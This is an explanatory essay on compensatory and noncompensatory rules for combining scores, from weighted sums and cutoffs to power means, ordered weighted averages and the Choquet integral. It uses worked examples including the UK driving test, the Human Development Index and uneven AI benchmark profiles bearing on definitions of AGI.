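# Compensatory and noncompensatory rules for combining scores, and which of them fit judgments about AI

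## How can several scores be turned into one verdict?

An aggregation rule turns several scores into a single score, rank or pass/fail verdict. Schools use these rules to turn marks in different subjects into a final grade, employers use them to choose between applicants, and testing firms use them to order AI systems on a leaderboard. Under a compensatory rule, a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A noncompensatory rule lets some low scores decide the result no matter how high the others are. Two examiners can agree on every mark a candidate earned and still disagree about whether the candidate should pass, because one lets strengths make up for weaknesses and the other doesn't.

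Most of the vocabulary comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options when aims conflict. A criterion is one point of view from which to judge an option, such as cost or safety. Roy and Bouyssou's *Decision-aid* defines it more exactly as a function that gives each option a number, so that two options can be compared from that point of view alone by comparing their numbers. A profile is the list of all the scores of one person, option or AI system. A cutoff is the lowest score that counts as enough, on one criterion or on a total. Educational testers call it a "cut score", which NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines as a point on the scale where the treatment of a score changes.

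Building each criterion already involves choices. Roy and Bouyssou compare a wait that averages 30 units of time and hardly varies with one that averages 25 but can run anywhere from 5 to 60. A criterion that records the average favours the second wait, while one that penalises very long waits may favour the first. So even a single number in a profile can depend on an unstated decision about how much short waits make up for long ones.

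### Four rules, three candidates

Suppose three candidates take three tests, each scored out of 100. X scores (90, 90, 20), Y scores (60, 60, 60) and Z scores (75, 50, 70).

Decision analysts say that one candidate dominates another if it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Roy and Bouyssou point out that this comparison holds whatever anybody's values are. But real decisions typically contain few cases of dominance, according to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual on weighing options against several criteria. None of the three candidates here dominates another. X has the best score on two tests and by far the worst on the remaining one, and Y beats Z only on the second test. Any verdict on X, Y and Z therefore needs an aggregation rule.

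Four rules cover most cases. In the table, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are a candidate's scores, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights, and cᵢ is the cutoff on test i.

| Rule | Formula | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ | each weight one third | X first (66.7), then Z (65), then Y (60) |
| Conjunctive | pass if sᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every i | each cutoff 55 | only Y passes |
| Disjunctive | pass if sᵢ ≥ cᵢ for at least one i | each cutoff 85 | only X passes |
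| Lexicographic | A beats B if A scores higher on the most important test where they differ | third test most important | Z first (70), then Y (60), then X (20) |

The weighted sum is the standard compensatory rule. Its weights work as exchange rates between criteria. With equal weights, a point gained on one test cancels a point lost on another. X is 40 points behind Y on the third test but 30 points ahead on each of the other two, so X leads Y by 20 points overall. X would still have come first with a score of 16 on the third test, and a score of zero would have tied it with Y. Changing the weights can change the ranking. If the third test carries half the weight and the others a quarter each, Z wins with 66.25, Y gets 60 and X drops to last with 55. Adding scores makes sense only under certain conditions on the scales and on how far the value of one score depends on the others.

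The conjunctive rule passes a candidate only if every score reaches its cutoff. The manual's example is a shortlist for a job interview, where each applicant must reach a minimum on several criteria. With a cutoff of 55 on each test, only Y passes, even though Y has the lowest average of the three and doesn't have the top score on any test. X misses one cutoff by 35 points and Z misses one by 5, but the rule treats both failures the same.

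Under the disjunctive rule, a single score at or above its cutoff is enough. On the manual's shortlist, this would admit anyone who showed potential on any one of the key criteria. X passes with 90 on the first test, and the 20 on the third has no effect. Decision analysts usually call the disjunctive rule noncompensatory, but the label fits loosely, since one high score makes up for every low one. Middling scores can't add up to a pass, however, so a candidate with (84, 84, 84) would fail despite an average far above X's.

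The lexicographic rule ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie. Z wins with 70 if the third test is ranked most important, and X wins if either of the other two is. The manual reports that this kind of rule has contributed little to public decision-making, which is unsurprising, since a one-point lead on the top criterion outweighs any deficit on the others.

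So the same nine numbers give X, Y or Z depending on the rule, even with no measurement error or disagreement about the facts. Someone could also manipulate the result by changing a rule's settings. A cutoff of 55 on every test excludes Z, while a cutoff of 50 would admit Z alongside Y. According to the manual, screening by cutoffs is sound when the cutoffs exist independently and rest on accepted reasons, such as a safety limit. Choosing them after seeing how the options scored may introduce an unintended bias.

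### Real rules are often mixed

Few institutions use one of these rules in its pure form. The British driving test is a familiar case. Its examiners record three kinds of fault: a dangerous fault involves actual danger, a serious fault is potentially dangerous, and a driving fault (often called a "minor") is neither. As the government page *Driving test faults and your result* sets out, a candidate passes with no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous fault. In one line:

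pass if driving faults ≤ 15 and serious faults = 0 and dangerous faults = 0.

The limit of 15 minor faults applies to a total, so it is compensatory. A candidate who parks well can make more minor faults at junctions and still pass. The ban on serious and dangerous faults is noncompensatory. DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, the handbook of the agency that runs the test, tells examiners to ask whether a fault would fail a candidate whose drive was otherwise perfect. A single serious fault therefore fails a driver who made no other faults, even though a driver with 15 scattered minor faults passes.

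The guide also lets the examiner treat a repeated driving fault as a serious one, so a candidate who keeps failing to check the mirrors can fail with fewer than 16 driving faults. Eyesight has no minor category, so being unable to read a number plate at the required distance is a serious fault. The designers of the test let weaknesses offset one another where the harm is small, but not where somebody could get hurt.

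Another common mixture works in stages. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe shoppers who discard most of a large number of products with a conjunctive screen, then weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the few that remain. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, mentions a similar method, which eliminates options that fall below a minimum on any criterion and then applies a compensatory method to the rest. In the example above, a minimum of 50 on each test removes X, and Z (65) then beats Y (60) on the average. X won on the average alone, and Y won under the stricter conjunctive rule.

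### Ranking, passing and describing

A rule also has to deliver the kind of answer that someone wants. Ranking puts candidates in order. Passing or failing assigns each candidate to a category fixed in advance. Describing lays out the profile and leaves it uncombined. Roy and Bouyssou illustrate the difference with examinations: an ordinary exam sorts people into those who pass and those who don't, while a competitive exam produces an order. They treat description as a task in its own right, because sometimes a clear account of the options and their consequences is all that anybody needs. (They also list choosing a single best option, which for present purposes is a ranking where only the top place matters.)

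Roy and Słowiński (2013), in *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method*, say an analyst should first settle what type of result the method must produce, and only then ask, among other things, whether compensation between criteria is acceptable. Two of their cases show why. The Paris transport operator evaluated 12 possible metro extensions on six criteria to inform a priority order, so each project's place depended on the other eleven. A company that received invitations to bid for contracts used nine criteria to put each week's new files into four categories, from acceptance without restriction to unhesitating refusal. A file's category did not depend on what else had arrived that week.

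Of the four rules, the weighted sum and the lexicographic rule rank candidates, while the conjunctive and disjunctive rules only pass or fail them, so they can't be used to choose among five candidates that all pass. Setting a cutoff on the total score turns a ranking into a pass-fail rule, but the choice of cutoff needs its own justification. The top-ranked candidate may still not be good enough, since the whole field may be weak.

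### Why AI systems make the choice of rule matter

When profiles are fairly even, the choice of rule matters little. If one person scores (80, 78, 82) and another (60, 62, 58), none of the four rules can rank the second person higher. People fairly often have even profiles. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one kind of human skill often predicts ability at similar skills, whereas current AI systems get excellent results on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. The difference is one of degree, since nobody is equally good at everything. But an AI system can be far above people in some abilities and below them in others, which makes its profile more like X's than Y's.

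Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take a model's score on a test, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual reasoning. These average about 0.49, which makes the model look moderately better than people. With cutoffs at the human average, a conjunctive rule fails the model and a disjunctive rule passes it. This is only an illustration, since it uses two tests and compares the model with human experts only in mathematics. The result also changed quickly, as the later Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both tests.

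Newer systems are still uneven, though. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models scored 100% when one success within a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across the whole family. Across the benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. These figures overstate how often models fail at simple things in general, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one model had already failed in a trial. They are still good evidence that "any" and "every" rules can give different scores for the same set of answers.

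At the other extreme, Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of what recent models can do. But models' abilities may be uneven even within mathematics. In August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models still did not seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. Gowers argued that if they were, their speed would have led to many more results. Gowers expected this assessment to become outdated quickly, and it may have, but it shows that mathematics can be treated as one criterion or divided into many.

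Whether an AI system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whether it counts as transformative AI both depend heavily on how such profiles are combined. AGI is an AI system about as broadly capable as a person, though definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

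The word "general" suggests breadth but doesn't specify how many gaps a general system may have. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, faced this problem when judging Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. From one prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. Asked to recreate a famous poetry course, it first produced an accurate but joyless website and did not detect the problem on its own. Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". From the same results, someone who counts successes could call the model AGI without the "almost", while someone who requires every important ability to reach a cutoff could refuse to call it AGI at all.

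"Transformative" refers to a system's effects. Karnofsky allows for a system that lacks many human abilities but still transforms the world by outperforming humans in a relatively small number of domains, for instance by speeding up scientific research. That sounds closer to a disjunctive rule, unless the missing abilities limit the ones the system has. The same profile of scores could then fail as general and pass as transformative without contradiction, because the two judgments may call for different rules.

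## What does a weighted sum assume?

Candidate X ranked first under an equally weighted sum, which assumes that a point is worth the same on every test, at every level of the scale, and whatever the candidate scored on the other tests. Decision analysts have worked out how far each assumption can be relaxed before adding the scores stops making sense.

### When scores can be added

The standard theory comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose book on decisions with several objectives appeared in 1976. The central question in its chapter on trade-offs, Keeney and Raiffa's *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (1993) in the later edition, is how much achievement on one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement on another. In their additive value model, an analyst converts each score into a value, then weights the values and adds them:

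v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's score on criterion i. The value function vᵢ turns that score into a number from 0 (the worst level) to 1 (the best), and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The plain weighted sum is the special case where every value function is a straight line.

Equal improvements on a criterion are often not equally valuable. *Evaluation and Decision Models*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, follows Thierry, a Belgian engineering student who chose a second-hand sports car in 1993. One of his criteria was the time a car took to cover a kilometre from rest. Thierry wanted something close to 28 seconds and had little use for a car slower than 29, so going from 29.6 to 29 seconds was worth much less to him than going from 29 to 28.3. An analyst can plot how value changes with time by asking which pairs of cars seem equally good. In a simulated interview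 of this kind, Thierry would pay an extra 1,000 euros to save 0.3 seconds at the slow end of the range, and the same amount to save only 0.2 seconds nearer the fast end.

Value functions and weights take care of the first two assumptions. Addition also requires mutual preferential independence, which is harder to give up. It means that preferences over any group of criteria don't depend on the levels of the other criteria, provided the options share those levels. Wine is the classic example of a failure. Many people prefer white with fish and red with meat, and adding a score for "white" to a score for "fish" can't represent that preference. Bouyssou and colleagues, who give this example, also warn against confusing the condition with statistical independence, since two strongly correlated criteria, such as a car's acceleration and its pick-up in traffic, can still satisfy it.

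With three or more criteria, an additive value function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, according to the standard result that Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate. (Two criteria need a separate condition on trade-offs.) But the theorem only says that suitable value functions exist, and the usual ways of finding them assume more. Smith and Dyer's example is a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of health, l is years lived and u(c) is the value of yearly consumption. This person's preferences pass the test. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of any two lives:

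ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c)

Suppose an analyst asks which health quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, but the additive model needs about 0.45, the midpoint on the logarithmic scale. If the analyst builds value functions from the natural answers and adds them, the model may rank some lives in the wrong order, because better health is worth more to someone who will enjoy it for longer. Most practitioners ask this kind of question anyway, so they also assume that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same at every level of the others. Smith and Dyer call this difference independence and recommend checking it separately.

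### Weights depend on the scales

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another. A weight expresses such a trade-off only once the units are fixed. Suppose candidate A scores 80 out of 100 on a written test and 5 out of 10 in an interview, while candidate B scores 60 and 9. With equal weights of one half, A wins by 42.5 to 34.5. If the interviewers report the same marks out of 100, A has 80 and 50 and B has 60 and 90, so B wins by 75 to 65, although neither candidate's performance has changed. Dividing the interview's weight by ten relative to the test's would restore the original ranking.

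Criteria can be put on a common scale in several ways, and the choice can change which option ranks first. Bouyssou and colleagues divided each of Thierry's figures by the largest figure among the cars under comparison. With 14 cars, a Nissan narrowly beat a Peugeot. When they cut the list to four and kept the same weights, the Peugeot narrowly beat the Nissan, because the largest figures had changed. Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, found a similar reversal in a made-up choice between four land-management plans. They weighted four criteria equally and scaled them first by the best and worst possible results, then by the best and worst results among the four plans, and the top two plans swapped places. Adjusting the weights to the new scales would have prevented this, but the weights would no longer have been equal.

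How important price is compared with safety depends on which prices and levels of safety are at stake. If all the cars cost within 50 euros of each other, price should get very little weight, even from a buyer who cares a lot about money. People tend to miss this. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights that people gave when asked directly about importance did not change with the range of outcomes, although the standard model requires them to. In swing weighting, a better method, people compare moving from worst to best on one criterion with moving from worst to best on another. Bouyssou and colleagues note that these questions are about as hard to answer as questions about equally good pairs of cars.

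### A balanced option that no weights can pick

Even with carefully chosen weights, a plain weighted sum can never select certain options. Take three options with scores of (90, 10), (10, 90) and (48, 48) on two criteria. None of them dominates another. Let the first criterion have weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second 1 − w. The totals are:

- (90, 10) gets 90w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 80w
- (10, 90) gets 10w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 80w
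- (48, 48) gets 48, whatever w is

The first two totals always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The balanced option therefore loses for every w. It would have to score 50 on both criteria to tie, and it would then tie only if the weights were equal.

Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, describe a version of this problem, which they call the Korhonen paradox, with quality and cheapness as the two criteria. They report that it caused trouble in Poland, where the law required public bodies to publish a tender's criteria and weights in advance. Organisers had to choose between the cheapest, worst offer and the best, most expensive one. Some added side constraints. Others added vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which was legal but made the tenders less transparent and created an opportunity for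 corruption.

The failure comes from the straight-line value functions, not from addition. If an analyst adds the square roots of the scores with equal weights, the balanced option gets about 13.9 and each of the others about 12.6. This curved value function makes the first points on a criterion worth more than later ones. A cutoff of 40 on both criteria would also select the balanced option. Whether anything needs fixing depends on what the scores represent. If they are sums of money the owner can spend freely, (90, 10) is better than (48, 48), and the weighted sum ranks them correctly. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, gives an example where balance matters. A sensible person may prefer three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefer three of each to six pairs of trousers. No fixed value per garment can produce both preferences.

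### What "noncompensatory" means exactly

The usual formal definition comes from Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*. Write P(x, y) for the set of criteria on which option x is better than option y. Preferences are noncompensatory if, for any four options x, y, z and w:

if P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), then x is preferred to y exactly when z is preferred to w.

The verdict depends only on which criteria favour each side, not on by how much. If x beats y by one point on two tests and loses by 80 on the third, the verdict must be the same as if x had won by 80 twice and lost by one. Both the lexicographic rule and a simple majority of criteria satisfy this definition. Fishburn points out that some compensation is still possible, since two minor criteria together may outweigh a major one that outweighs either of them alone.

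The conjunctive rule doesn't satisfy Fishburn's definition, although it is usually called noncompensatory. With a cutoff of 55, a two-point lead matters if it separates 54 from 56, while a 30-point lead between 60 and 90 changes nothing. The broader everyday meaning, that some low scores can't be made up for, covers both the conjunctive rule and the rules that fit Fishburn's definition. Bouyssou (1986), in *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), proposed four variants of that definition, which differ in how they treat criteria where the options tie. A reviewer thought the paper's ultimate aim was a scale that ranks all aggregation procedures by how compensatory they are, and judged that goal still far off.

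Outranking methods put much of Fishburn's idea into practice. Bernard Roy and others developed them in France from the late 1960s, after running into difficulties with value functions in practical work. As Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, explains, the oldest and simplest is ELECTRE I, where option x outranks option y if two conditions hold:

1. The criteria on which x is at least as good as y carry at least a set share of the total weight.
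2. On no other criterion does y lead x by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

The weights here work like votes rather than exchange rates, so rescaling a criterion has no effect on them. Suppose that each of the three tests has one vote, and that a candidate needs two votes to outrank another, but a lead of more than 35 points against it on any test is a veto. The candidates from before are X (90, 90, 20), Y (60, 60, 60) and Z (75, 50, 70). X beats both Y and Z on the first two tests but outranks neither, because it trails Y by 40 points on the third test and Z by 50. Z outranks Y because it wins two tests and trails by only 10 points on the other.

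That leaves X incomparable with both of the others. ELECTRE I ends with a shortlist in which no option outranks another and every excluded option is outranked by something on the list. Here the shortlist is X and Z, with X included only because nothing outranks it. Bouyssou and colleagues warn that not all options on such a list are good candidates. Majority comparisons can also form cycles. When Bouyssou and colleagues compared Thierry's 14 cars by a simple majority of five criteria, they found a cycle that passed through every car, each at least as good as the next on three or more criteria. Requiring four criteria removed the cycles but left many pairs undecided. Defenders of outranking reply that a forced ranking would hide real uncertainty about how the options compare.

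### When a sum behaves like a strict priority order

A rule's formula doesn't always show how it behaves, and a weighted sum can rank options in exactly lexicographic order. Suppose four yes/no criteria have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and an option's total is the sum of the weights of its yeses. An option with a yes only on the first criterion gets 8, so it beats an option with a yes on only the other three, which gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first criterion where two options differ always decides between them. Each of the 16 possible profiles gets a different total, from 0 to 15, so no two profiles tie.

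This depends on the scores being yes or no. With the same weights and scores out of 100, an option with (60, 0, 0, 0) gets 480 and one with (50, 100, 100, 100) gets 1,100, so the other criteria more than make up for a ten-point deficit on the first.

Every weighted sum of yes/no criteria satisfies Fishburn's definition, even one with equal weights, because a lead on a yes/no criterion comes in only one size. The definition is much more restrictive with finer scales. Fishburn proved that if every criterion has at least three levels that matter, a noncompensatory rule that always produces a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, must be lexicographic. This helps to explain the cycles among Thierry's cars. A majority rule ignores the size of leads and gives no criterion absolute priority, so it can't always produce a consistent ranking on finely graded criteria.

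### Why people use cutoffs and priorities

One reason is that trade-offs are hard work. Amos Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) models a person who picks a desirable feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats with another feature until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked early, but the order is partly random, so the same person may choose differently on another day. Someone looking for a flat might first drop everything above a certain rent, then everything far from a station. The procedure needs no arithmetic and is easy to justify to others. Its main flaw, which Tversky acknowledged, is that the surviving option isn't guaranteed to be better than the discarded ones. A flat discarded for costing slightly too much may have been far better in every other way.

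Simple rules can also be accurate. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) tested a rule called take-the-best on judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule goes through yes/no clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league. It stops at the first clue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest. In a computer simulation, take-the-best got about 66% of the comparisons right, roughly the same as multiple regression, which fits a weight to every clue. The result shows that a rule can leave out most of the information and lose little accuracy. It doesn't show that weighting is a mistake in general, because it comes from one set of cities and take-the-best gives the same answers as a weighted sum with steeply falling weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1.

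Cutoffs discard information about how far each score is from the line, and outranking methods similarly ignore the size of a lead up to the veto threshold. Bouyssou and colleagues argue that this information is often worth little. For example, Thierry's braking scores were averages of a magazine's verbal ratings, which he had coded from 0 to 4, and it's hard to say what a difference between 2.33 and 2.66 means. They add that people may lack the time to work out a full value function or may answer inconsistently, and that a group may never agree on the trade-offs.

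This is a good argument for using coarse categories when the measurements are coarse, but a weaker one for a sharp cutoff, because an unreliable score near the line can turn a pass into a fail by chance. Thierry used both approaches. He first dropped cars with poor brakes or road-holding, which he considered useless for racing however powerful the engine. He then dropped dominated or slow cars, and weighed price against performance among the few left.

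### The Human Development Index

In its 2010 report, the United Nations Development Programme changed how it calculates each country's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. The index had been the ordinary average of three component scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It became their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. For the three candidates discussed earlier, the geometric mean is 64.0 for Z, 60 for Y and 54.5 for X, so X falls from first place to last because of one very low score.

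*What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, defends the change, arguing that the less a country has of something, the more it should benefit from an improvement. Under the old average, a gain in health earned the same credit whether the country was healthy or in the middle of an epidemic. The new formula still belongs to the additive family, since ranking countries by a product is the same as ranking them by a sum of logarithms. The change altered the shape of the value functions, and with it every exchange rate between the components.

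In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) objected to the new exchange rates between components. Take a poor country with a health score of 0.5 and an income score of 0.2, and hold schooling fixed. Under the old average, a gain of 0.01 in income offset a loss of 0.01 in health. Under the geometric mean, a gain of about 0.004 is enough, because income is the lower score and so each increase in it counts for more. In a rich country with 0.9 on both, the required gain is still about 0.01. The change was meant to stop strengths from covering for weaknesses, but in a country like the first one, it reduced the income gain needed to offset shorter lives. Ravallion found that the new index had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, while valuing extra schooling at many times its economic return. He proposed an alternative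 index.

The critics also pointed to the effect on particular countries. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) held the data constant, changed only the formula, and found sizeable downward revisions for countries with low scores, a disproportionate number of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The defender replied that people should judge a method by its principles, whether or not they like its results. That is fair, but Ravallion's objection is also about principles, because it concerns how much income should make up for a lost year of life. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed that figure, although any index that combines life expectancy with income implies one.

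## Can a rule be set between "all" and "any"?

When every criterion has the same cutoff, a conjunctive ("all") rule passes a candidate whose minimum score reaches the cutoff, and a disjunctive ("any") rule passes one whose maximum score does. The ordinary average lies between the minimum and the maximum. The Human Development Index moved part of the way from the average towards the minimum when it adopted the geometric mean. Three families of rules can be adjusted to fall at different points between the minimum and the maximum. Power means use a single exponent to do this, ordered weighted averages use a weight for each rank in the profile, and the Choquet integral uses a weight for each group of criteria.

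### Power means

To take the power mean of n positive scores, raise each score to the power p, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The formula has no value at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so mathematicians fill the gap with the geometric mean. For the three candidates from earlier, X (90, 90, 20), Y (60, 60, 60) and Z (75, 50, 70), the results are:

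| Exponent p | Name | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | minimum | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 41.5 | 60 | 63 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 54.5 | 60 | 64.0 |
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 66.7 | 60 | 65 |
| 2 | quadratic mean | 74.4 | 60 | 65.9 |
| towards +∞ | maximum | 90 | 60 | 75 |

A higher exponent gives a higher result unless all the scores are equal, as Y's are, so Y stays at 60. X leads at p = 1, but Z overtakes X once p drops below about 0.82, and Y overtakes X at about 0.41. The winner therefore depends on how much balance should count, and not only on whether it should.

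The exponent p changes how much a gain on one criterion counts relative to the same gain on another. A small gain on criterion i counts (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain on criterion j. For X, an extra point on the weak third test counts as much as an extra point on the first test when p = 1, 4.5 times as much when p = 0, and about 20 times as much when p = −1.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) builds a score for AI systems from this family, and labels the geometric mean "moderately non-compensatory" and the harmonic mean "strongly non-compensatory". The two differ in kind, not just in degree. The harmonic mean of three scores is always less than three times the lowest one, so X's 20 keeps X below 60, and behind Y, however well X does on the other two tests. The lowest score sets no such limit on the geometric mean. X would draw level with Y by scoring about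 104 on each of the other two tests, which is impossible only because scores stop at 100. As long as no score is zero, the geometric mean is a compensatory rule, but making up for a low score takes large gains elsewhere.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so (100, 100, 0) and (10, 10, 0) get the same result. Exponents below zero have the same effect. Fourati avoids this by replacing any score below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶, but then the choice of floor has a large effect. The geometric mean of (100, 100, 0) is about 0.2 with that floor and about 21.5 with a floor of 1. A zero may only mean that the test was too hard to detect a candidate's limited ability, so the combined score can depend heavily on how the tester built the bottom of the scale.

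The same problem can arise without any zeros. If the examiners had added 50 points to every score on every test, X's geometric mean would be 111.1 and Y's 110, so X would move ahead of Y. Z would still come first, with 114.5. Grabisch, in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, lists this dependence on the starting point of the scale among the drawbacks of such means. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this drawback. However, multiplying everyone's interview marks by ten can change the ranking under a weighted sum, but not under the geometric mean.

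### Ordered weighted averages

Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, introduced a rule whose weights attach to ranks within the profile. First sort the scores from best to worst and call them b₁, b₂, …, bₙ. Then compute

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Z's scores in order are 75, 70 and 50. With weights of 0.1 for the best score, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.6 for the worst, Z gets 7.5 + 21 + 30 = 58.5. For another candidate, the weight of 0.6 may fall on a different test.

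All the weight on the best score gives the maximum, and all of it on the worst gives the minimum. Orness measures how close a set of weights is to the maximum:

orness = ((n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + 1·wₙ₋₁ + 0·wₙ) / (n − 1)

Orness is 1 for the maximum, 0 for the minimum and 0.5 for equal weights. Andness is one minus orness. For the weights just used, orness is (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.25, so andness is 0.75.

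| Weights (best, middle, worst) | Orness | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.75 | 83 | 60 | 71 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.5 | 66.7 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.25 | 48 | 60 | 58.5 |

This family can also select the balanced option (48, 48) over (90, 10) and (10, 90), which no plain weighted sum could do. Giving the worse score slightly more weight is enough. With a weight of 0.55 on the worse score and 0.45 on the better one, the lopsided options get 46 each and the balanced option gets 48.

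An ordered weighted average can't make one criterion count more than another. Swapping a candidate's marks on the first and third tests leaves the overall score unchanged, even if the third test is the one the employer cares about. Grabisch describes ordered weighted averages and weighted sums as "orthogonal" in an intuitive sense, since the only rule that belongs to both families is the ordinary average.

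Ordered weighted averages are well suited to words like "most". The simplest reading of "most" is a counting rule, which passes a profile if at least a stated number of scores reach a cutoff. For example, at least four of five scores reach 60 exactly when the fourth-best score is 60 or more. A counting rule is therefore an ordered weighted average, in this case with weights (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), followed by a cutoff.

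A more gradual reading starts with a function Q(r) that says how fully a share r of the criteria counts as "most". Suppose Q is 0 up to a share of 30%, then rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at 80%. Each rank gets the weight that one more criterion adds:

wⱼ = Q(j/n) − Q((j − 1)/n)

With five criteria, Q takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 1, so the weights are (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0). A profile of 95, 90, 80, 60 and 10 gets 18 + 32 + 24 = 74. The 10 has no effect, because four criteria out of five already count fully as "most". The score is higher than the profile's ordinary average of 67, even though the weights have an orness of 0.45, slightly on the "all" side. Orness describes the weights as a whole and doesn't predict whether a particular profile will score above or below its ordinary average.

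### The Choquet integral

Sometimes two criteria partly measure the same thing, or are worth more together than separately. Neither power means nor ordered weighted averages can treat one pair of criteria differently from another. Grabisch's example is a school that leans towards science and marks mathematics, physics and literature from 0 to 20, with weights of 3, 3 and 2.

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted sum | Choquet integral |
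|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.63 | 14.9 |

The weighted sum ranks A first despite a weak mark in literature. Suppose the school prefers C, who has no weak subject. Grabisch attributes this mismatch to overlap between the two sciences. Students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics too, so the sum partly counts the same strength twice.

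The remedy is to weight groups of subjects as well as single subjects. A capacity, written μ, gives every set of criteria a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its number. The number for a set is the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of an option that is perfect on those criteria and worthless on all the others. Grabisch's capacity is:

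- 0.45 for mathematics alone or physics alone
- 0.3 for literature alone
- 0.5 for mathematics and physics together
- 0.9 for literature together with either science
- 1 for all three

The two sciences together get little more weight than one of them alone, while a science and literature together get more than the sum of their separate weights.

The Choquet integral adds up a student's marks in layers, starting from the lowest mark, and weights each layer by the capacity of the subjects that reach it. Student A has at least 10 in all three subjects, which contributes 10 × 1 = 10. The next 6 marks, from 10 to 16, are in mathematics and physics only and contribute 6 × 0.5 = 3. The last 2 are in mathematics only and contribute 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. The total is 13.9. B gets 10 for the marks common to all subjects, 2 × 0.9 for physics and literature, and 6 × 0.3 for literature alone, for a total of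 13.6. C gets 14 + 1 × 0.9 = 14.9 and comes first.

In general, sort the scores from lowest to highest as s₍₁₎, …, s₍ₙ₎, and set s₍₀₎ = 0. Write S₍ᵢ₎ for the set of criteria that hold the i-th lowest score and every score after it in the order. The Choquet integral is the sum, for i from 1 to n, of

(s₍ᵢ₎ − s₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(S₍ᵢ₎)

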